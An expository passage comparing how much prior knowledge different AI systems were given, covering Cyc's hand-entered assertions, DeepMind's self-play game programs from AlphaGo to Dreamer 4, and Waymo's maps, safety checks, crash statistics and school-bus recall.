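In 2016 Lenat said Cyc was essentially done, apart from specialist knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) covered its commercial launch through a new company, Lucid. But learning never replaced hand entry. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that people still checked every assertion before it went into Cyc.

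Entry did become cheaper. On Liu's figures, the first 1.5 million assertions cost about $60 million, or $40 each, and the next 28.5 million cost about $140 million, or $5 each. Some of the drop may be due to easier material, because companies had already written down many of the business rules added to Cyc later. Automatic methods also had some success. In a 2009 project, simple programs proposed facts and Cyc checked them, which enlarged the common-sense knowledge in a research version of Cyc by 30 per cent. In 2006, however, when a Cycorp program turned English into assertions, human reviewers judged only about half of them correct.

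The obstacle was that Cyc never became good at turning ordinary English into assertions, though by about 2001 it could turn its assertions into stilted English. Around 1991 Lenat had put the break-even point at about 10 million facts. Cyc passed that figure by 2015 and has since tripled it. Learning to read more likely depends on something that entering more facts does not supply, though it is possible that the real threshold is higher.

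Outside assessments were mostly unfavourable. In *CYC* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland examined how Cyc handled old problems such as the nature of substance and causality, and found its solutions disappointing. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who is sympathetic to hand-built knowledge, reported in *Evaluating CYC* (2016) that the AI community regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". But he and Marcus had pointed out a year earlier that nobody had published a systematic evaluation, so outsiders could not tell what Cyc could do. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's reception may have been lukewarm because the system was closed.

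The best evidence in Cyc's favour comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where it helped doctors search heart-surgery records. According to Liu, Lenat said that the project needed about 120,000 new assertions, and that Cyc already had 95 per cent of the assertions it used to answer queries. If so, general knowledge carried over to a specialist field, as he and Feigenbaum had predicted. But the 95 per cent figure is Lenat's own, and some former employees said on an online forum that simpler, purpose-built software might have worked about as well for some clients.

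### The case for reliability

By 2023 chatbots could discuss almost anything. Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc was worse at conversation, slower, and often not broad or deep enough, but argued that it was more reliable. A language model produces plausible text, which may be false. When one doctor asked ChatGPT for a source, it gave a convincing reference to an article that did not exist. In answer to Lenat and Marcus, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and where each fact came from.

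That is an advantage in medicine, for example, where someone has to check the answer. But a traceable answer may still be wrong. Cyc often builds arguments a hundred steps long. If every step were 99 per cent reliable and errors were independent, such an argument would hold only 37 per cent of the time. Many steps are true by definition, and Cyc also weighs opposing arguments, so the real figure should be higher. Nobody outside Cycorp can say how much higher because, as Liu points out, Cyc never took part in public benchmarks. The chatbot errors are also a weak comparison, because language models have improved greatly since 2023.

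Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's statements, or generate millions of obvious truths for it to train on, and the model could translate English into CycL. When the Cyc team tried this with GPT-3, the translation looked almost right at first, but it had a date, rather than a person, touching a blue object. Even so, they thought repairing such a translation might be easier for Cyc than starting from the English alone. The reasoning in 1987 was that a large store of common sense would make reading possible, but by 2023 Lenat was looking for help with reading from a system to which nobody had given such a store.

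### Needing knowledge and writing it down

Lenat's programme combined two claims: that a learner needs a great deal of knowledge to cope with the unexpected, and that people must write this knowledge down in a formal language before the learner can do much for itself. Language models fit well with the first claim but are evidence against the second, because they acquired a great deal of knowledge about everyday life by learning to predict text.

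Liu offers a rough measure of how much neural networks learn. With 26 letters and a space, a random character carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. English carries only about 0.8 bits a character, because most of it is predictable, and neural networks can compress it to about 1.0 bits. They therefore capture (4.75 − 1.0)/(4.75 − 0.8), or about 95 per cent, of what is predictable. If they understood nothing, almost all the predictable structure in writing would require no understanding. This argument is suggestive but incomplete, because spelling and grammar account for much of the predictability, and the missing 0.2 bits a character add up to 20 bits over a 100-character sentence, which leaves plenty of room for misunderstanding.

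Lenat doubted that text would be enough because writers leave out what everyone knows. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, for example. But text contains indirect evidence of such things. A story about a cat that nearly suffocates makes sense only if cats breathe, and a model trained on enough stories can learn the connection without anyone stating it.

People still supplied the knowledge, by writing trillions of sentences for one another. But they did not have to pick out the common sense, agree on categories and translate it all into logic, the work that took up Cyc's 2,000 person-years. Engineers have a similar choice with self-driving cars. They can write rules for a car or let it learn from recordings of people driving, and some now start from models pretrained on internet data.

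Cyc's failure to take off is evidence against the specific forecast that enough entered facts would make a machine start learning on its own. It does not show that hand-entered knowledge is worthless. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of more than 30 researchers, still calls for a broad, reusable store of knowledge reminiscent of Cyc. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have also disagreed about whether a mind's content or its architecture matters more.

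### Supply, experience and result

Over four decades, and at a cost of about $200 million, people supplied Cyc with about 30 million assertions, some 10,000 named contexts and more than 1,100 reasoning methods. Apart from its users' questions and facts that programs extracted from text, it had very little experience of its own. It can answer questions in fields that its staff have prepared and explain each answer step by step, and it has supported a small company for decades. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected it to be learning mainly by reading by the mid-1990s, but it never reached that point.

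## Go and other games: learning without human examples

Cyc's staff spent forty years adding knowledge to one system. Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, instead built a series of game-playing programs, giving each new one less human knowledge than the one before. Each new program played at least as well as the version DeepMind matched it against. These programs are strong evidence that a general method with enough practice can succeed without human examples. How far the result extends depends on what knowledge DeepMind left in and which features of the games made it possible to remove the rest.

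### From human games to the bare rules

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround the most territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible games, too many for any program to search. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning and games, nobody had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so engineers could not program in expert knowledge as they had for chess.

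AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, began by learning from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. It was right 57.0 per cent of the time on new positions, and 55.7 per cent without hand-made descriptions of the board, so those descriptions added little. The network then improved by playing earlier versions of itself, and a second network learned to predict the winner from 30 million more positions, each from a different self-play game.

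During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead by searching a tree of possible move sequences. One network suggested moves to try and the other judged the resulting positions, with help from quick games that a simpler program played to the end. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. The network trained only to copy human moves guided the search better than the stronger network that had trained further through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

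AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), also removed the hand-made features and the quick games. They even dropped a standard rule against filling in one's own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero started with random network settings and the rules of Go, and repeated four steps:

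1. The network takes the current and recent positions of the stones. It returns a probability P for every move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move along the line.
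3. The program plays the move it tried most often, then does the same for the other side. (For the first 30 moves it picks at random in proportion to the number of tries, so that games differ.) When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. The program adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its forecast closer to the actual result. The new network guides later games if it wins more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the current best one.

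At each point in a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score:

Q + c × P × √(total tries) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second part is large for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries them. So the search starts with those moves and shifts towards moves with a high Q.

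Suppose there are only two moves, A and B, c is 1, and the network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. If the positions after A average a value of 0.10 and those after B average 0.20, the search will try B about 1,300 times out of 1,600, even though the network gave A four times the probability.

The program then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, summed over all moves:

(z − v)² − Σ π ln P

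Here z is the actual result, −1 or +1, and π is the share of tries that each move received. The full version adds a small penalty on large network weights. In the example, the second term starts at about 1.35 and would fall to its minimum of 0.49 if the network's probabilities matched the search's 19:81 split. The search plays better than the network alone because it looks ahead, so the network always has a stronger player to copy. That player consists of the network plus the rules of Go.

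AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A person who played five games a day for 50 years would finish about 91,000, so AlphaGo Zero played more than 50 lifetimes of Go. Assuming 150 moves a game, its search ran about a trillion simulations. Because the program was given the rules, the search computed the position after each move exactly.

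Silver and colleagues also trained the same network on human games alone. This version was stronger at first and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same self-play method but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. But Master also kept the hand-made features and quick games, so we can't tell from the match whether these or the human games made it weaker.

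### One method for several games

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaGo Zero had turned each Go position into eight training positions by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change the position's meaning. Because chess pawns only move forward, Silver, Hubert and colleagues did not build this symmetry into AlphaZero, as they describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). AlphaZero still won 61 per cent of its Go games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. This fits the earlier finding that built-in symmetry can matter less as data grow, although AlphaZero also trained on twice as many positions per update.

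In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours and then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion program full of hand-written chess knowledge. It won 155 and lost 6. It also won 91.2 per cent of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo. Chess24 reported that critics had objected to an earlier match against Stockfish because Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute per move. In the 1,000-game match, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran with its championship settings.

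AlphaZero's training times were short, but it played a huge number of games in that time, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), a preliminary account, reported 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi. AlphaZero used the same general method for each game, but DeepMind trained a new network from scratch each time, so the chess network could not play shogi.

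*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which replaced the game rules used in search with a learned model. One part of MuZero turns the board into an internal description. Another takes that description and a possible move, and predicts the next description and any immediate reward. A third predicts good moves and the likely result. MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, moves and results correctly, so the internal description need not look like a board.

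MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same method also beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the real rules, even when the search ran about a hundred times longer than in training.

MuZero still practised under the real rules. While it trained, a perfect simulator carried out its moves, listed the legal moves in the current position, ended the game and reported the winner. MuZero had to learn the consequences of moves from this practice before it could use them to plan.

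### How blank the slate was

Even without human games, people supplied these programs with a good deal:

- a perfect simulator that could run millions of games
- a clear signal of who had won
- the tree search
- a network that looks for the same patterns all over a grid

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus objected to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. He treats thinking as a product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three categories, but AlphaGo Zero had tree search, a pattern-detecting network, the rules and the board's symmetries before it played a game.

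Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the screen and score, without search or rules. He assumed that this program would fail at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero's built-in structure explained part of its success. He also thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more of that structure.

MuZero is the best test of that prediction. Marcus was wrong about the rules, since DeepMind removed them from the planner without weakening its play. He had also expected a system for both Atari and board games to need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero did need an extra part, the learned model, but that model contained no facts about any game when training began.

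The evidence supports him on tree search. After training, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On this scale, a 200-point gap gives the stronger player about a 75 per cent chance of winning, so the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000. Search also matters during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with a standard method that does not plan ahead, MuZero learned more slowly and reached a much lower score.

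The evidence on how much network design matters is mixed. Two changes to AlphaGo's network, a deeper design borrowed from image recognition and the merging of its two networks into one, each raised its rating by about 600 points. But AlphaZero won at both Go and chess, even though its grid-pattern design suits Go much better than chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Replacing its grid-shaped output for chess and shogi moves with a plain list slowed training slightly and barely changed the final result. None of these experiments removed the pattern detectors altogether, so they do not test Marcus's claim that the detectors were essential.

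Much of the dispute is about what counts as knowledge given to the system. Silver and colleagues listed only knowledge of the particular game, while Marcus counted every design decision. Tree search and 30 million human positions are both given to the system, but the search worked for dozens of games and the positions only for Go. DeepMind had shown that it could remove the most specific knowledge while keeping the most general.

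Marcus's remaining objection is that success in Go, chess and shogi is weak evidence about other problems, because in these games two players with opposite interests see the whole board and chance plays no part. The AlphaGo Zero researchers agreed that their method applied most directly to games of this kind. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) acknowledged that highly skilled systems often failed when their tasks were slightly modified.

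### Why StarCraft needed human games

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only part of what the opponent does. A player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game. DeepMind's program for it, AlphaStar, began with human examples. (Marcus had earlier used the same name for the Go programs.)

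Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), first trained AlphaStar to copy the play in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. That alone put it above 84 per cent of ranked players. Twelve versions then trained for 44 days in a "league", where their opponents included saved copies of earlier versions. Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies, because strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Some versions in the league therefore trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The final version ranked above 99.8 per cent of players.

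AlphaStar needed the human games because a learner can improve only on strategies that it tries. Suppose AlphaStar has learned to fight with ground troops. Switching to aircraft takes a long sequence of correct choices, and badly flown aircraft lose to well-managed troops, so a system learning by trial and error would give up on aircraft before it learned to use them well. If a plan needed 20 particular choices in a row, and a random player had a one-in-ten chance of making each, the player would complete the plan about once in 10^20 attempts. In Go, even two random players eventually finish a game and one of them wins, so a system can learn from its first games.

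AlphaStar used human knowledge throughout its training. Training penalized it for straying too far from the network trained on human games, and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues tested a smaller version on one map, with and without human data. The full method reached a rating of 1,540, and the version with no human data reached 149, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0. Human data were essential within the test's limit of 10 billion steps, but the test leaves open whether far more practice could replace them.

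### Practising inside a learned model

AlphaStar and the Go programs could play as many games as their makers could afford. When real trials are expensive, a learner can instead practise on events that a world model predicts.

MuZero had already learned such a model, but it used 20 billion frames of each Atari game. At 60 frames a second that is about 93,000 hours, roughly as long as a sixteen-year-old has been awake. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), EfficientZero, a later program of the same family, played each of 26 games for only two hours and reached a median score of 116 per cent of the human level. DQN, the earlier Atari program that Marcus praised as closer to a blank slate, reached 96 per cent with 500 times as much play. EfficientZero's scores varied widely, though, and it beat the human player in only 14 of the 26 games.

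Dreamer, another program that learns a world model, was trained to play Minecraft, which has a new random world each time. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every Dreamer agent trained found diamonds without human examples within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's normal 20 steps a second. The agents did receive rewards for intermediate items, which made the search much easier than a reward only at the end would have.

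*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned a model of Minecraft from recordings of play and practised only inside that model. It was the first program to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. Using a hundredth of the data, it substantially outperformed an OpenAI program that also learned from recordings. Practice inside the model gave better results than copying the recorded players. Unlike Dreamer, however, Dreamer 4 needed recorded play to learn from.

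A learned model is useful only where its predictions are accurate. In Go, MuZero kept improving as it searched for longer. In Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 simulations a move, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate. A policy can also learn to exploit a model's mistakes, choosing actions that the model predicts will earn rewards but that fail in the real environment.

### What changes on a road

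Vinyals and colleagues named self-driving among the problems that resemble StarCraft, because both require quick decisions with incomplete information. But roads lack three features that made self-play work in games.

AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go, so it could compute the consequences of its moves. A car cannot do the same, because the laws of motion and the traffic code do not determine whether a cyclist will swerve or a driver will give way. Engineers must instead write a simulator or train a model, and either may be wrong.

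Failure is also harmless in a game. AlphaZero began by playing at random and lost millions of games to itself. A car that began by driving at random would be too dangerous even for the two hours of practice EfficientZero needed. Training on recorded driving avoids that danger, but crashes are rare in ordinary driving, so the recordings include few examples of what happens just before one.

Finally, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent holds up against everyone, so a program can prepare for people without ever playing one. Driving gives no such guarantee, because drivers also have to cooperate. Two cars that meet on an unmarked road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Copies of one program could settle on either side and never crash in training, but if they settled on the left, they would be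 dangerous in France. Self-play in a simulator, which the Gigaflow project later used for driving, makes failure harmless, but designers still have to supply the local conventions separately.

### Supply, experience and result

| Program | Supplied | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules, tree search, 30 million human positions, hand-made features | About 30 million games against itself | Beat the European champion 5–0 |
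| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, tree search, board symmetry, grid-pattern network | 4.9 million games in three days | Beat the version that defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaZero | Rules, tree search, grid-pattern network | 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi | Beat champion programs in both |
| MuZero | Tree search, grid-pattern network, a perfect simulator for practice | 20 billion frames of each Atari game, plus separate self-play for each board game | Matched AlphaZero and set a new Atari record |
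| AlphaStar | 971,000 human games, kept in use throughout training | 44 days of league play | Ranked above 99.8 per cent of players |
| EfficientZero | Tree search, game score | Two hours per Atari game | Median score 116 per cent of human level |
| Dreamer | Rewards for diamonds and items on the way | 100 million steps of Minecraft | Found diamonds without human examples |
| Dreamer 4 | Recorded Minecraft play | Practice only inside its own model | Found diamonds without practising in the real game |

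## Waymo: maps, lidar and hard limits around a learned driver

A car cannot learn by losing, as a Go program does, so Waymo, the self-driving arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, gives its cars a great deal in advance, including detailed maps, three kinds of sensor and limits on what the learned driver may do. Its cars have also driven farther with nobody at the wheel than any others, more than 270 million miles by Waymo's count at the end of June 2026.

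### From desert races to a few large models

The approach grew out of three races for driverless vehicles that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. In the first, no vehicle got as far as eight miles along a desert course of about 140 miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file with the coordinates and speed limits of the whole route, so the vehicles did not have to choose a route. As Stanley drove, its lasers picked out flat ground nearby, and its software used those patches to learn what drivable ground looked like to the camera, which saw farther.

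The last race took place on the streets of a disused air base, among other cars and under California's traffic laws. DARPA supplied a map of the lanes and stop signs, and Carnegie Mellon University's car won with a program made up largely of hand-written rules.

Google hired leading members of both winning teams and in 2009 started its own project, which became Waymo in 2016. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in an August 2026 interview (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that the company at first relied on many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. It gradually replaced them with a few large ones.

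In a chain of separate modules, engineers decide what each one passes to the next. If a pedestrian detector passes on only a position and a speed, the module that plans the path never receives the detail that a man at the kerb is looking back at a child, however much data the team collects. Like a false assumption given to a learner, the design rules out every way of driving that depends on the missing detail.

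### How the car chooses a path

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from December 2025, sets out the current system. It works in four steps:

1. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines recent data from the cameras, lidar and radar. It outputs a list of objects with labels, and also embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that hold whatever training has found useful.
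2. A slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is otherwise clear.
3. A "world decoder" takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do, draws a map of the lanes and proposes a path for the car.
4. A separate onboard program checks the proposed path.

The learned part is end-to-end in the sense that, during training, an error in the final path leads to corrections back to the encoder, so the data determine which details the encoder keeps. But the system must also output objects, signs and lanes in a form that other programs can read, because the checks depend on them. For example, a program can test whether a path runs a red light only if its input includes the light and its colour.

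Some checks need only simple physics. A car moving at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs a distance of at least v²/2a to stop. On a dry road, where a is around 8 metres per second squared, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres a second) needs about 12 metres. If rain cuts a to 4, it needs about 24 metres. A path that requires the car to stop within 15 metres is therefore possible on the dry road but not on the wet one.

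Compliance with traffic law is harder to check because a program must first work out which rules apply. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Thirumalai calls the checking program a "hard backstop" but also describes it as AI-based. Even if the limits are hard, a learned program can misjudge whether one applies.

The protection also depends on the checker making different mistakes from the driver. If the driver proposed a dangerous path once in a million miles and the checker caught 99 per cent of them, one would get through every 100 million miles. But if the driver missed a cyclist and the checker used the same list of objects, the checker would miss the cyclist too and approve the path. Waymo calls the checker independent, but the decoder that proposes paths also produces signals for checking them, so the two probably share some errors.

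The full-sized models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as teachers and trains smaller models to reproduce their behaviour, which is called distillation. The driver also improves through reinforcement learning in a simulator, where another model, the Critic, scores its driving. The Critic also searches road recordings for poor driving, and Waymo generates better versions of those moments as training data. Waymo used to depend heavily on recordings of people driving, but its driverless miles now far exceed the miles in those recordings.

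### Two meanings of "prior"

Two of Thirumalai's ten lessons seem to contradict each other about giving a system prior knowledge. The second is that HD maps are "a powerful 'prior'", while the third is that large models let the data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant.

The two statements are compatible if they refer to different things. A map records facts about one place, and Waymo can correct it when the road changes. A brittle prior is an engineer's general judgement about which details matter, such as that a pedestrian can be described by position and speed alone. Such a judgement may be wrong without anyone noticing, and the error applies in every city.

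Waymo's car also treats the map as one more input alongside the sensors. Suppose the map is right 99 times in 100 when it shows a lane as open, and the car then detects a row of cones that is 1,000 times more likely to be there if the lane is closed. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of open and end at about 10 to 1 in favour of closed, whereas a car that took the map as certain would drive into the cones.

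Waymo has therefore removed human judgement mostly from the steps between input and output. People still choose the sensors, the map, and the physical and legal limits on the output. Thirumalai told Axios that in training, visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing, but gave no figures. The blog post does not compare the same driver with and without a map. Waymo's record shows that a car with these sensors, a map and limits can drive well, but not how much each one contributes.

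### Opening a new city

Waymo plans to launch in Munich, starting by mapping the streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). After these steps in its American cities, the company has offered driverless rides first to employees, then to people on a waiting list, and finally to anyone with the app.

Waymo now moves through these stages quickly. In July 2026 it announced that it would soon begin driverless trips for employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. By early September it was gradually admitting the public in three of the four (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In Dallas and Houston, it took about six months to go from a waiting list to a service for everyone. In Phoenix, its first city, Waymo took more than four years to go from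 its first test drives in 2016 to opening driverless rides to the public in October 2020.

Comparing later cities with Phoenix overstates Waymo's progress, because the company was still developing the driver itself there. Waymo's announcements also give dates, not hours of mapping or test driving, so it is unclear from them whether each city needs less preparation or the company has more people and cars to do it. But software now does much of the mapping. The driver produces its own map of the lanes as it drives, and an automated system keeps the stored maps up to date.

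By November 2026 Waymo served 15 cities and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *自动驾驶，还没有赢家* ("Self-driving has no winner yet"), a 2026 commentary by the Chinese outlet 网易科技 (NetEase Technology). Most of those rides are in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator figures showing 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger.

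The cars are just as concentrated. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio.

### Knowing how to drive and showing it

Waymo says it maps a city because doing so "jump-starts" validation, letting its cars carry passengers without a driver from the first trip. Validation means gathering evidence that the car is safe, which is separate from giving it the knowledge it needs to drive. An examiner can pass a teenager after less than an hour on the road because people who stop at one red light nearly always stop at the next, but nobody can assume that software will be as consistent.

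Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it enters a new area, changes its vehicle or releases an important software update. The criteria combine measurements with human judgement, because no single measure is enough. Deaths, the outcome that matters most, are so rare that even very many miles of driving provide little data about them.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how many miles it would take. Suppose a car's true death rate is r per mile. The chance of no deaths in m miles is then e^(−rm). To rule out a rate of r with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent, so

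e^(−rm) = 0.05, which gives m = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the statistical rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

In early 2026 Waymo reported that its fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, which would cover that distance in about 16 months. But one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes where another vehicle ran into a Waymo car. Counting both deaths in full makes Waymo look worse against the national rate, which counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. The national rate also covers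 rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

The calculation also treats all the miles as if one driver had driven them. Waymo changes its software often, and an update can make the driver worse in some respect, so miles from before an update are weaker evidence about the car on the road today.

Testing a driver's safety takes far fewer miles when the events being counted are more frequent. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have about 0.22 crashes per million miles that kill or seriously injure someone. By the rule of three, 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show a rate no worse than that. Human drivers have 3.90 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, so fewer than 800,000 miles without one would be enough.

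### The crash record

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers. The table covers 170.7 million driverless miles through the end of 2025 and gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Crash type | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | −92% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | −83% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |

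The first row is based on about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 38. Such a small count could partly reflect luck, but its 95 per cent upper limit is about nine, still less than a quarter of 38. Waymo's update to June 2026 covers more than 270 million miles and reports reductions of 95 per cent in serious crashes, 82 per cent in all injury crashes and 93 per cent in injury crashes with pedestrians.

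The figures for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.90 to about 2.65, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 per cent to 73 per cent.

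Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. It had 10 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 262 the benchmark predicts, and 57 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 102. The rear-end advantage is probably smaller in part because a careful driver can do less about being hit from behind.

The comparison has several limits. Waymo does the analysis itself, though Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer reviewed and includes work with the insurer Swiss Re. The human average includes drunk, tired and newly licensed drivers. The comparison leaves out freeways, and all the miles are on roads that Waymo has mapped, so the record is good evidence about this service but weak evidence about how the same driver would do on an unmapped road. The comparison also does not directly measure breaches of traffic law that cause no crash.

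### School buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo's engineers knew this simple rule, yet from September 2025 the company's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still on.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator. The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software that used a new method to predict other road users' intentions. Based on those predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved on to get out of its way.

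The car had a rule to stay stopped and a rule to keep clear, and a change in its predictions made them conflict. Cyc's rules often conflicted in the same way. Waymo's fix ranks staying stopped above keeping clear. The company's account does not mention the checking program, so it is unclear whether that program lacked the rule, misread the signals or accepted the same mistaken reason for moving.

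Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations over seven weeks and no collisions. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, which works out to one citation per 1.2 million miles, although citations surely miss some cases. At that rate, by the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 3.6 million miles of ordinary driving for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. A staged test with a school bus might have found the fault in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought to repeat it with the new software.

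The incidents continued after the fix. Austin's school district documented 19 and asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it had complied.

A later case had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had behaved correctly until the worker replied, but the system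 gave the false answer more weight than its own sensors.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

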